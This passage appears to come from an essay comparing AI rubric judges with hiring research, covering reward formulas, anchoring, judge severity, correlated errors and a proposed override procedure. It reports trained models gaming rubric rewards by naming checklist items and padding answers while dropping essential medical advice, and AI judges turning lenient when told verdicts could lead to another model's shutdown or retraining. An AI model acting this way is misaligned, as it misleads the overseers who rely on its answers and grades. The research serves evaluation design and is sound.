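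reward = judge(prompt, answer, all criteria)

A program rescales that rating from 1–10 to 0–1.

Models trained on the judge's own total had the best overall results on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the grading criteria, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The way these benchmarks are scored doesn't explain the result. HealthBench scores also come from a formula applied to criteria, which if anything should have favoured combining the judge's scores by formula, and GPQA-Diamond has known correct answers.

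A judge that does better without a formula may still benefit from a rubric. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on the judge's overall rating scored 23.9% on HealthBench when the judge had no rubric and 35.9% when it had one. The criteria evidently helped even though no program added up the scores.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions several times, with the same criteria and training algorithm but different ways of turning the criteria into a reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no part in the training, then scored the trained models' answers on two measures. Coverage is the HealthBench score under criteria written for each case, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

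| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, judged in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Judge's own total | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The judge's total beat the weighted sum by 10.7 points on appropriateness and 2.8 on coverage, and the researchers found the same pattern with a model twice the size. The judge's total also did better in general dialogue, but it helped much less in science. Every medical reward in the table left the model well below its untrained score on appropriateness, though the judge's total lowered that score less than the weighted sum did.

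Changing the weights didn't help the formula in the medical experiment, which suggests that badly chosen weights weren't why it did worse, though Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. Gunjal and colleagues also found little difference when they removed the importance labels from the rubrics, with HealthBench scores of 38.8% without labels and 37.2% with them. Both results fit the older finding that the exact weights often matter little.

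Length doesn't explain it either. Training with a weighted sum made answers about four times as long, but a version of the training that kept them 42% shorter hardly made them any more appropriate.

Judging the criteria in groups helped much more. With their wording unchanged, it recovered 8.9 of the 10.7 points that separated the weighted sum from the judge's total. The judge still had some discretion, because it gave each group a single verdict, and a program then added up the verdicts. The result suggests that the main problem was awarding points for each criterion separately, and that fixing it doesn't require giving the judge complete freedom over the total.

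A judge giving an overall rating may also notice faults that the rubric leaves out, such as urgent advice buried under pages of padding. That would be useful private information, which justifies an override in hiring. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mentions that Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) blamed a similar decline in quality on rubrics that left out important failures. The two explanations could both be true, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

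The fourth of the six predictions was that a formula would match the outcome better than the judge's own total. It therefore fails for plain weighted sums in these training tests. The evidence on fixed answers is mixed. Formulas predicted job performance better than people did, but for applicants who had not spent months practising against the formula. In the medical experiment, the model produced about 150,000 answers in a single training run, and the algorithm kept reinforcing whatever scored well. A small flaw in a formula might barely affect a hiring decision but can greatly change how a model behaves after that much training.

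### How easy criteria buy back an essential one

A judge could grade two answers to the laptop question with a smaller pass-or-fail rubric. Answer C gives only the correct deadline. Answer D gets the deadline wrong but includes two harmless reminders.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct return deadline | 0.4 | Pass | Fail |
| Says to bring the receipt | 0.3 | Fail | Pass |
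| Says to include the charger | 0.3 | Fail | Pass |
| Weighted sum | | 0.4 | 0.6 |

D wins, although a customer who follows it may lose the right to a refund. Raising the deadline's weight to 0.7 would put C ahead here, but with 20 minor criteria in the rubric, the deadline would need a very large weight to prevent the same problem.

Training makes this worse because some criteria are easier to learn than others. Suppose a model gets the deadline right half the time and mentions the receipt 20% of the time. Learning to mention the receipt every time raises its average reward by 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. Although the deadline has a higher weight, getting it right 60% of the time instead of 50% raises the average reward by only 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04.

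*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found this incentive before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice and still score higher if it also named a checklist item.

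After training, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. AI judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two thirds of comparisons and another in more than nine tenths.

The effect varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing. In science, just naming an item earned little because the criteria required details such as a specific derivation. The model's science answers became less appropriate because it added correct material nobody had asked for.

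### Making essentials essential

One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in the group. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls its version ProRubric. A language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups based on the stages of the task, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model also gives each group a failure clause, a condition, which might be delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

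When criteria are grouped, how much a model gains from meeting an easy one depends on how often it meets the others in the group. Suppose a group has one easy criterion and two others, and the model meets each of those two half the time, independently. Meeting the easy one then earns the group's full credit only a quarter of the time. If the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, meeting the easy one earns full credit 81% of the time.

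A different remedy is to check the essential criteria first. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which covers tasks with images, sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Other criteria affect the reward only if the answer passes this check.

These rules have different effects on answers C and D.

| Rule | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
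| Weighted sum | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| One group of all three criteria | 0 | 0 |
| Deadline alone, two reminders grouped | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Same groups, but a wrong deadline cancels the reminders | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gate on the deadline | 0.4 | 0 |

Grouping alone doesn't put C ahead, because no arrangement of the three criteria makes the rest of the credit depend on meeting the deadline. Grouping needs a failure clause to do that, whereas a gate does it directly. In the medical experiment, though, removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, so most of the benefit came from grouping. Partial credit within groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit.

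Stricter rules also leave the model with less to learn from. When all the medical criteria were in one group, every answer to a prompt got the same score about two thirds of the time, and coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. When there are several groups, credit is still added up across them. ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, and padding remained a problem.

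The evidence for gating is less direct. Models trained with the gated rewards scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 visual benchmarks than models rewarded only for a verified final answer. But the gated method also used more detailed rubrics, automatic checks on individual criteria and rescaled scores, so the gain can't be credited to the gate alone.

Both remedies also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. The reward model in that study scored 95% of criteria correctly. If a judge were that accurate on each of three essential criteria and its errors were independent, it would wrongly fail a good answer on at least one of them about 14% of the time. With a gate, one such mistake loses the answer its whole reward, whereas in a weighted sum it loses only that criterion's credit.

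### Equal weights that don't count equally

Even without a gate, a formula can give an easy criterion far more influence than its stated weight suggests. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges whose score for each criterion reflects how much more probable they find "yes" than "no". They define a criterion's gain as

gain = average score when an answer meets the criterion − average score when it does not

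A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. Suppose a judge easily spots whether an answer mentions the receipt, so the gain is 20, but is unsure about return deadlines, so the gain is 5. If the receipt has a weight of 0.3 and the deadline has a weight of 0.4, the receipt's influence is 6 and the deadline's is 2.

Fan and colleagues tried the natural correction, dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, and it mostly made rankings worse. They used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on a harder one. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies random error. If both scores in the example vary randomly by 2 points, the error becomes 0.1 for the receipt and 0.4 for the deadline.

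Clipping worked better. It finds a typical low score and a typical high score among all the scores for the current set of answers, then moves any score outside that range to the nearest end. Scores inside the range keep their differences, but one extremely confident judgment can't dominate the total. This raised the two figures to 77.2% and 16.1%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, clipping raised the share from 84.9% to 85.4% on the first dataset and from 37.0% to 42.1% on the second.

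Clipping also helped in training. Mistral-7B's average score on WritingBench was 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores, and 52.2 after training on the clipped scores.

However, the "right order" in the ranking tests is based only on the number of criteria each answer meets. By that standard, answer D should rank above answer C, so clipping does not stop easy criteria from substituting for essential ones. Another of the paper's findings is that the rubrics' official importance weights did not reliably improve rankings. The same standard is a poor test of those weights, because it counts every criterion equally and the weights are meant to make some count more.

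### Minimum scores in hiring

Employers have long used rules like these gates. A delivery firm may require a driving licence before it considers an applicant's interview, and a good interview can't make up for not having one. Hiring specialists call a system multiple-cutoff if applicants must reach a minimum on each of several measures, and multiple-hurdle if they must pass one stage to reach the next. Employers can still use a weighted sum to rank the applicants who remain.

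Minimum scores make sense when strength elsewhere can't make up for the missing quality. They are harder to justify for qualities that can partly substitute for each other, such as experience and speed of learning, because a cutoff rejects strong applicants with one modest weakness. Unreliable scores add to the problem, since an applicant whose true ability is exactly at the minimum will score below it about half the time if the test's errors are equally likely in either direction.

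The hiring studies that favour formulas mostly tested regressions and equally weighted sums, which let strengths make up for weaknesses, so they are not evidence against adding scores in general. They suggest using pass/fail gates only for the few criteria where a failure, such as a wrong deadline or a missed emergency, makes the rest of an answer worthless.

It can be harder to identify those criteria for an AI judge than for a job. A driving licence is a clear job requirement, but a language model often writes the judge's rubric and labels some criteria essential. In the medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues generated, 31% of the criteria were labelled essential, or more than two per question. If the model labels a minor detail essential, a gate will give zero to good answers that omit it.

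A strict minimum also causes a different problem in training than in hiring. A firm that rejects every applicant can advertise again, but if every answer to a prompt gets zero, the training algorithm has no differences to learn from, even when some answers were much closer to passing than others.

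## What else moves an AI judge's scores, and does it move interviewers too?

Most of the outside influences on an AI judge's scores also affect interviewers. Both give different scores when they know someone else's verdict, and both can be harsh or lenient, although AI judges seem to differ more from one another. The way a scale is numbered also affects AI judges and, to some extent, people. The clearer differences are that an AI judge has no job to protect and can grade the same answer again without remembering the first time. It also tends to make the same mistakes as other AI judges.

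### An earlier score

One rule of structured interviewing is to keep side information, such as test scores, away from the interviewer. For an AI judge, side information is often an earlier score. If a system keeps revising an answer until it passes, the last round's result can easily end up in the judge's next prompt.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect on eight judges. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the text and the rubric. In the second, a note added that the text was a revision. In the third, the note also gave an attempt number and a previous score, which was a random number below 4 and so contained no information about the text.

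Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the full note than with no note, and the eighth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. The small Llama-3.2-3B had the largest drop relative to the spread of its own scores, at 0.71 standard deviations.

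The full note included an attempt number as well as a score, so the score may not have caused the whole drop. The judges may also have reacted more to being told that the text had failed before than to the score it received. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave almost the same score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but on a summary task, each extra point in the earlier score raised its new score by about 0.27.

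The judges had some reason to lower the score, because a real earlier score would be some evidence of quality and nobody told them this one was random. But a developer who asks for a second grading usually wants an independent one, and a judge that defers to the first grading repeats its mistakes.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found this in 441 cases from a system that checks whether marketing messages follow the rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. For the other 219, which the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%.

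A warning to ignore the earlier label prevented that last loss, but it did not help on the one scoring task where the researchers tried it. Asking for step-by-step analysis made the drop on that task larger. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable.

People respond to irrelevant numbers too. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. *Anchoring and Adjustment in Unstructured Interviews*, a University of Cape Town dissertation, notes that researchers have widely observed this effect in structured interviews. The fifth prediction was that side information would shift scores even when the answer stayed the same, and it holds for most of these AI judges.

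### Harsh and lenient judges

Sunkavalli's 12 AI judges differed in average severity by up to 219 points on the 1,000-point scale for Portuguese essays. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who looked only at correlations would have seen little difference between the judges.

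Sunkavalli found that the two trained raters of each set of English essays differed in average score by about 1% of the score range, while the 11 AI judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. The range across 11 judges will usually be wider than the gap between two people, but the standard deviation of the judges' averages was also 8 to 15 times the one implied by the raters' averages. The raters' training may account for some of the difference, since the judges had only a prompt.

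Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite would have failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays even though people had given them passing scores.

A judge's severity can also change when its provider updates the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. All five version changes in the study shifted the average by more than chance would explain, although the smallest shift was 19 points. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms might conclude that its students' writing had become much worse. An employer knows when it has replaced an interviewer, but users of an AI judge may not know that the model has changed, because some model names point to whichever version the provider currently runs.

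### Calibrating judges and interviewers

The usual remedy is to have the judge score some anchor essays that people have already scored, then subtract its average difference from the human scores. With ten anchor essays, this reduced the judges' average error from 191 points to 167. With 100, it fell to 160. The error here is the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight and splits neatly into two parts:

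(total error)² = (severity)² + (remaining error)²

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of the 12 judges. It was 189 points too harsh and had a total error of 243, so correcting its harshness perfectly would leave an error of about 153 and make it one of the most accurate. Llama 3.3 70B was among the judges closest to the human average, at only 30 points too generous. Correcting that would only reduce its total error from 183 to about 181, and it would end up the least accurate. Judges should therefore be compared after calibration.

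Even then, calibration leaves a lot of error. With 100 anchor essays, the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were also harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, which subtracting a single number can't fix.

Rescoring anchor essays can also reveal a version change. Sunkavalli estimates that rescoring the same 20 essays would very probably have detected four of the five shifts. Reliably detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, would have taken about 100 essays.

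Interviewers also differ in severity, even in very structured interviews. Hartwell and Campion (2016), in *Getting on the Same Page*, followed 118 interviewers through more than 20,000 interviews that used all 15 components of structure. Once a year, each interviewer received an email comparing their average rating with everyone else's.

The first email slightly narrowed the gap between lenient and severe interviewers. On a seven-point scale, a typical lenient interviewer's average fell from 5.52 to 5.44, and a typical severe one's rose from 5.20 to 5.23. Extreme averages tend to move towards the middle anyway, but Hartwell and Campion estimate that this explains only part of the change. Every interviewer got the emails, so there was no comparison group.

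The benefit of feedback stopped growing after two rounds. Two interviewers saw each applicant, and among interviewers who stayed for the whole study, the correlation between the two ratings rose from 0.81 to 0.92 after two rounds, then fell to 0.87 after the third.

The typical lenient and severe interviewers started 0.32 points apart, or about 5% of the scale. The equivalent gap between AI judges on the Portuguese essays was 128 points, or about 13% of the scale. The comparison is rough because the interviewers rated different applicants on a different scale.

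Hartwell and Campion think feedback works because interviewers compare themselves with their colleagues and feel accountable for their ratings. A program can correct an AI judge's scores directly, without relying on accountability, but the correction may stop working when the judge is next updated.

In a hiring simulation, they added back about as much variation in severity as the feedback had removed. The interviews' validity stayed at 0.41, but when the simulated firm selected the top 10% of applicants, 9% of the people selected changed. For AI judges too, a constant difference in severity cancels out if one judge grades every answer in a ranking, but not if different judges grade different answers.

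### Different numbers, same descriptions

An AI judge's grades can change when the numbers on its scale change, even if the descriptions stay the same. Kim and colleagues tested this with the reversed scale described earlier, in which 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. In 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the scale reduced agreement by over two percentage points more than a simple rerun did. On a ten-point scale, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 96% of the time, but gave the equivalent score on the reversed scale only 62% of the time. The larger Qwen3.5-122B was more sensitive to the reversal than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

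The proposed remedy is to score each answer on both scales, convert the reversed score to the original scale, and average the two. This takes an extra call, but the judge's grade no longer depends on which direction the developer chose.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, several of the same researchers (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers by the same criteria on a wider range of scales, 13 in all, and converted every score to a number from 0 to 100. On the other scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a scale from 0 to 5. Some of those scores would probably have changed on a rerun with the same scale. Scores differed more often on tasks that call for judgment, such as writing, than on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

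The worst results came from scales that few people would choose. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 16.0% on a scale from 6 to 7. A likely reason is that the judge tends to give round numbers. If it gives an excellent answer a 7 on the scale that ends at 7.2, the converted score is only 80.

The numbers on a scale also affect how people rate themselves. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, asked German adults how successful they had been in life, from "not at all" to "extremely". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number in the bottom half (0 to 5). When it ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose an equivalent number (−5 to 0). People may take a negative number to mean failure, but a zero to mean only a lack of success.

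GPT-5-mini reacted less consistently to the same change. Replacing the 0–10 scale with one from −5 to 5 raised its average converted score on Arena-Hard from 93.3 to 97.6, but lowered it on a set of science questions from 77.8 to 75.9. There is less evidence on whether reversing a scale affects people. *The direction of the response scale matters* (Salzberger and Koller) describes earlier findings as mixed and inconclusive. Scale numbering is a problem for human raters as well as AI judges, though the effects may well have different causes.

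### Guessing the grade from the rubric

Classifiers can also predict some of an AI judge's verdicts without seeing the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, classifiers read only the text of a criterion and predicted whether the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, would pass or fail an answer on it. They did better than chance on about 43,000 medical criteria and on a smaller set of criteria for research questions.

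This is less of a problem than it sounds, because even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria. Some criteria are harder to meet, so more answers will fail "names the correct starting dose" than "recommends seeing a doctor". Interview scores should also be somewhat predictable from the questions, since some questions are harder than others.

The result would be more worrying if the wording predicted the judge's verdicts better than it predicted experts' verdicts on the same answers. That would suggest the judge was relying on how a criterion sounds. The judge didn't react to many of the reversed criteria described earlier, which fits that explanation, but stronger judges may behave differently.

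### No career, no memory

Managers may overrule a hiring test because they value their autonomy or believe they are good judges of character. An AI judge has no career or professional standing to defend, but a description of what is at stake can still affect its verdicts. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which three judges received prompts saying that their verdicts could lead to the graded model's retraining, shutdown or deployment. The judges became less likely to label responses unsafe. Where they had labelled some responses unsafe without this information, the rate typically fell by 7% to 30% in relative terms.

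The researchers had expected the judges to be stricter when an unsafe model might be deployed, but the judges were more lenient then too. This makes it hard to tell whether they were in some sense protecting the other model or just reacting to a mention of consequences. Either way, a developer can leave the consequences out of the prompt, but a hiring manager always knows that the candidate may get the job.

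An AI judge can also grade the same answer many times from a fresh start, which an interviewer can't do with a candidate. Averaging those grades reduces random variation between runs, but in the essays Sunkavalli studied, this was only about a fifth of the variation that did not come from the essays themselves. Most of the rest came from judges differing in severity and disagreeing about particular essays, and rerunning the same judge fixes neither. Even with three runs averaged, the best AI judge had a larger error than a second trained rater on three of the four English essay sets.

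These differences weaken three of the six predictions. The first, that verdicts would depart from criterion scores, and the fourth, that a formula would beat the judge's own total, came largely from research on human inconsistency. Some AI judges are inconsistent too, but a developer can average out much of their random variation, which leaves less for a formula to improve. The sixth prediction, that departures from the formula will lose accuracy, relied on studies of managers and bail judges, who may have had personal reasons to overrule a score, such as defending their right to decide. An AI judge doesn't have that motive, though it may have learned biases in training.

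The predictions about halo, fluent reasons and side information depend much less on motives, so these differences do little to weaken them.

### Why a panel of judges helps less than it should

If several judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would cancel many of them out. AI judges often make the same mistakes, as the comparison with decision models suggested. Researchers measure this by recording which cases each judge gets wrong and correlating those records. A standard formula then estimates how many independent judges the panel is worth:

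effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges at the same correlation can't raise that figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

Kohli (2026) found those figures in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven companies on a set of short reasoning questions. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer would need reliable answers to identify that judge. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

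Choosing models from different companies helped very little. Their errors correlated at 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same company, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on these questions, which implies a correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16 between their errors. This probably overstates how independent people are, because the correct answer to each question was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most of them shared was not counted.

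Stronger judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open-weight models with frontier models on pairs of answers.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven companies | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
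| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier judges were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made many of their errors on the same pairs. Mixing in small models made the panel's errors more independent, but the mixed panel was less accurate on that benchmark, at 91.5% against 93.3% for the three frontier judges together. On a safety benchmark where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

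*RoPoLL* (2026) gives an even lower ceiling of 1.4 to 2.0 effective judges for a pool of 13. However, it seems to correlate the judges' scores rather than their errors, so the judges' scores may be similar partly because they correctly agree about which answers are good.

Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether one set of answers was better. In up to 28% of samples, the difference was statistically significant only if the researchers counted every judge's vote as separate evidence.

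Interviewers on a panel can share errors too, because they all watch the same performance and may all be charmed by it. Several separate interviews give the candidate more than one chance to do well or badly. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is to grade its answers to more prompts, which adds new evidence, while having more judges read the same answer does not.

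## How should a rubric evaluation be designed, and how can an override be tested?

A rubric evaluation should score each criterion separately, combine the scores with a fixed formula, and collect an overall judgment only at the end, if at all. Hiring research mostly supports this approach. The evidence from AI judges is patchier. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether letting them depart from the formula, with a recorded reason, makes their verdicts better or worse, though this could be tested with a fairly cheap experiment.

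### Kahneman's army interview

In the 1950s, interviewers in the Israeli army gave recruits overall ratings that predicted their performance poorly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, then serving in the army, had the interviewers score six traits separately instead, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), which he wrote with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, reports that a simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the intuitive ratings had.

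Kahneman still made room for intuition. He explained in an interview with UBS that after scoring the traits, the interviewers closed their eyes and wrote down an overall evaluation. "Intuition is okay, but you don't want to have it too early," he said. This late rating was useful too, and combining it with the average trait score gave the best predictions.

The late rating added to the average and could not replace it. It also followed a better interview, with specific questions about each trait, so the delay may not fully explain its success. The article gives no correlations, so it is unclear how much the late rating contributed.

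Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned the idea into the mediating assessments protocol, a procedure for decisions such as buying a company. The decision-makers choose a few key attributes in advance, rate each one independently on its own facts, and discuss the decision as a whole only when they can see all the ratings. A board considering an acquisition would go through the report chapter by chapter and agree a rating for each, unless it found a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud, which would end the discussion at once.

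The protocol has no formula. The article advises against explicit weights because executives reject them and because they leave no room for interactions between criteria. Only the second reason applies to AI judges, since they won't reject a formula. Even then, a developer can write many interactions into the formula, for example with a gate on essential criteria. There is little evidence for the protocol so far. The article describes a venture capital firm whose staff believe the protocol improved several investments, but says that measurable effects will take years to assess.

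Delaying an AI judge's verdict within a single call seems to make little difference, at least when the outcome is a human preference. Roy and colleagues come close to testing this by comparing a prompt that had the judge read a set of criteria and go straight to a preferred answer with one that had it score every criterion first. Across seven sets of criteria and three judges, scoring first changed agreement with human preferences by between −1.9 and +2.7 percentage points. On average, it raised agreement by 1.2 points for Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, and lowered it by 0.6 points for Kimi K2.5, the largest.

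### The procedure

| Step | Equivalent in hiring | Evidence from AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Define the outcome | Decide what counts as good performance in the job | Indirect |
| Write anchored criteria | Describe what each score level means | Mixed, with gains on some tasks |
| Hide side information | Keep test scores away from interviewers | Good |
| Score criteria separately | Rate each answer or trait on its own | Less halo, no clear gain in accuracy |
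| Fix the formula beforehand | Combine ratings statistically | Mixed, and poor for plain sums in training |
| Ask for an overall view last | Kahneman's late rating | Almost none when the view follows a formula score |

The developer has to **define the outcome**. For the laptop question, this might be whether a customer who follows the answer gets a refund, rather than which answer people like more. If the outcome is somebody's opinion, the developer also has to decide whose judgment to use.

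That choice can matter more than how well the judge applies the rubric. Pan and colleagues used a dataset in which four people compared the same answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then gave an overall preference. A program picked a winner only when one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When it used a person's own criterion ratings, it contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When it used the average ratings of the other three people, it did so in 28.8%. The program applied the rule perfectly both times. (The 0.6% may also owe something to halo, since people who already prefer an answer may rate it higher on everything.)

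**Criteria should be anchored.** The anchors for accuracy in the laptop rubric might define 5 as every fact matching the returns policy, 3 as a slip that wouldn't change what the customer does, and 1 as an error that could cost them the refund. Answer B gives the wrong deadline, so its accuracy score drops from 3 to 1 and its total from 3.6 to 2.8, against 4.1 for A. To make B win anyway, a judge would have to inflate a score in a way that plainly contradicts the rubric.

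Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that, on essay scoring and instruction-following tasks, adding representative examples and context increased agreement between AI judges and human graders, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it. On a set of chemistry exam answers, Rao and Callison-Burch raised a judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% by showing it five graded examples, which corrected 54 decisions but made 32 others wrong. The venture capital firm similarly replaced its A, B or C grades for founders with comparisons to named founders it already knew.

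**A judge should receive only the information it needs to grade the answer.** For an answer about returns, that includes the returns policy but not the name of the model that wrote it, an earlier score, another grader's opinion or a warning about what will happen to a model that fails. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, is an example. Its judge receives the task, a reference solution and the answer, always in that order, and isn't told where the answer came from.

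**Scoring each criterion in a separate call** reduces halo and removes the effect of the order in which criteria appear, which can be large. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) reports on a competition between automatic graders. One team found that reordering the criteria changed scores far more than rerunning the judge did. It scored one dimension per call and averaged the results from the original and reversed orders of the criteria within that dimension. Another team scored about twenty criteria separately, partly because it had found that ties were a major source of error for holistic judges.

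Separate calls for each criterion give a cleaner record of how the judge scored it before making an overall judgment. Accuracy is not a good reason to use them, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found no clear gain.

**Developers should fix the whole formula before they see any scores**, including how it treats criteria the judge can't assess. Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets a judge mark a criterion as one it can't assess, and the developer decides whether to skip that criterion, give it zero, give partial credit or count it as failed. Suppose the judge can't find the returns policy and declines to score accuracy for either laptop answer. If the developer sees the totals and then chooses to skip accuracy and rescale the other weights, B wins by 4.0 to 3.5, and the developer has in effect picked the winner.

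When nobody knows the right weights, Pan and colleagues suggest stating a range and naming a winner only if it wins under every weighting in that range. They tried this on human ratings of AI conversations, with four criteria that could each carry between 20% and 40% of the weight. The range settled 756 more of 30,425 comparisons than a stricter rule that required the winner to be at least as good on every criterion. The program contradicted the person's overall choice in 3.9% of these extra cases, compared with 0.9% of the cases the stricter rule had settled. On the other dataset, where the researchers inferred each person's acceptable weights from up to four earlier choices, the program contradicted the person's choice in 15.1% of the extra cases. Verdicts that depend on an added assumption about weights should therefore be labeled so that auditors can find them.

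The cases that remain unsettled are good candidates for human review. When Pan and colleagues used a simple equal-weight rule to decide more cases, 8.3% of its decisions were ones the range of weights could not settle, and these contained 54% of its wrong choices.

Before using the scores, a developer should also calibrate the judge on anchor answers that people have already graded, especially if there is a pass mark.

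### A controlled exception

The judge gives its overall view last, in a fresh call. It sees the question, both answers, the rubric, the criterion scores and the formula's total. It can depart from the formula's result only if it names a consideration that the rubric leaves out and quotes the passage that raises it. A program then saves the formula's result, the judge's choice, the reason, the quotation and the model version.

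In the laptop case, an acceptable entry would be "A tells the customer to post a damaged battery; the rubric has no safety criterion." The entry "B is friendlier" would fail, because the judge has already scored tone under the rubric. Disagreeing with a criterion score shouldn't count as an exception either. If the judge would now give A a 3 for accuracy, it should score accuracy again in a separate call that doesn't show which answer the change would help.

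This procedure is a proposal. The logging that Pan and colleagues recommend covers only cases that a rubric leaves open, and the hiring evidence is discouraging. In experiments by Neumann and colleagues, a statistical model predicted grades better on its own than when students adjusted its predictions, even within limits. The experiments don't show whether adjustments would help if students had to name something the model had missed.

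Showing the judge a total score may anchor it, as earlier scores do, and lead it to accept results it should question. The judge's stated reason may also not be what produced its choice, although requiring a quotation makes invented facts easier to catch. The log is therefore best treated as a list of claims to check against outcomes.

A developer can keep the judge from anchoring on the total by hiding it and entering the overall rating the judge gives at the end into the formula as one more score, but this doesn't identify what the rubric is missing.

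In training, it is probably safer to log exceptions without letting them change the reward. Otherwise, a model that produces thousands of answers might learn to write ones that lead the judge to make an exception.

### From repeated reasons to new criteria

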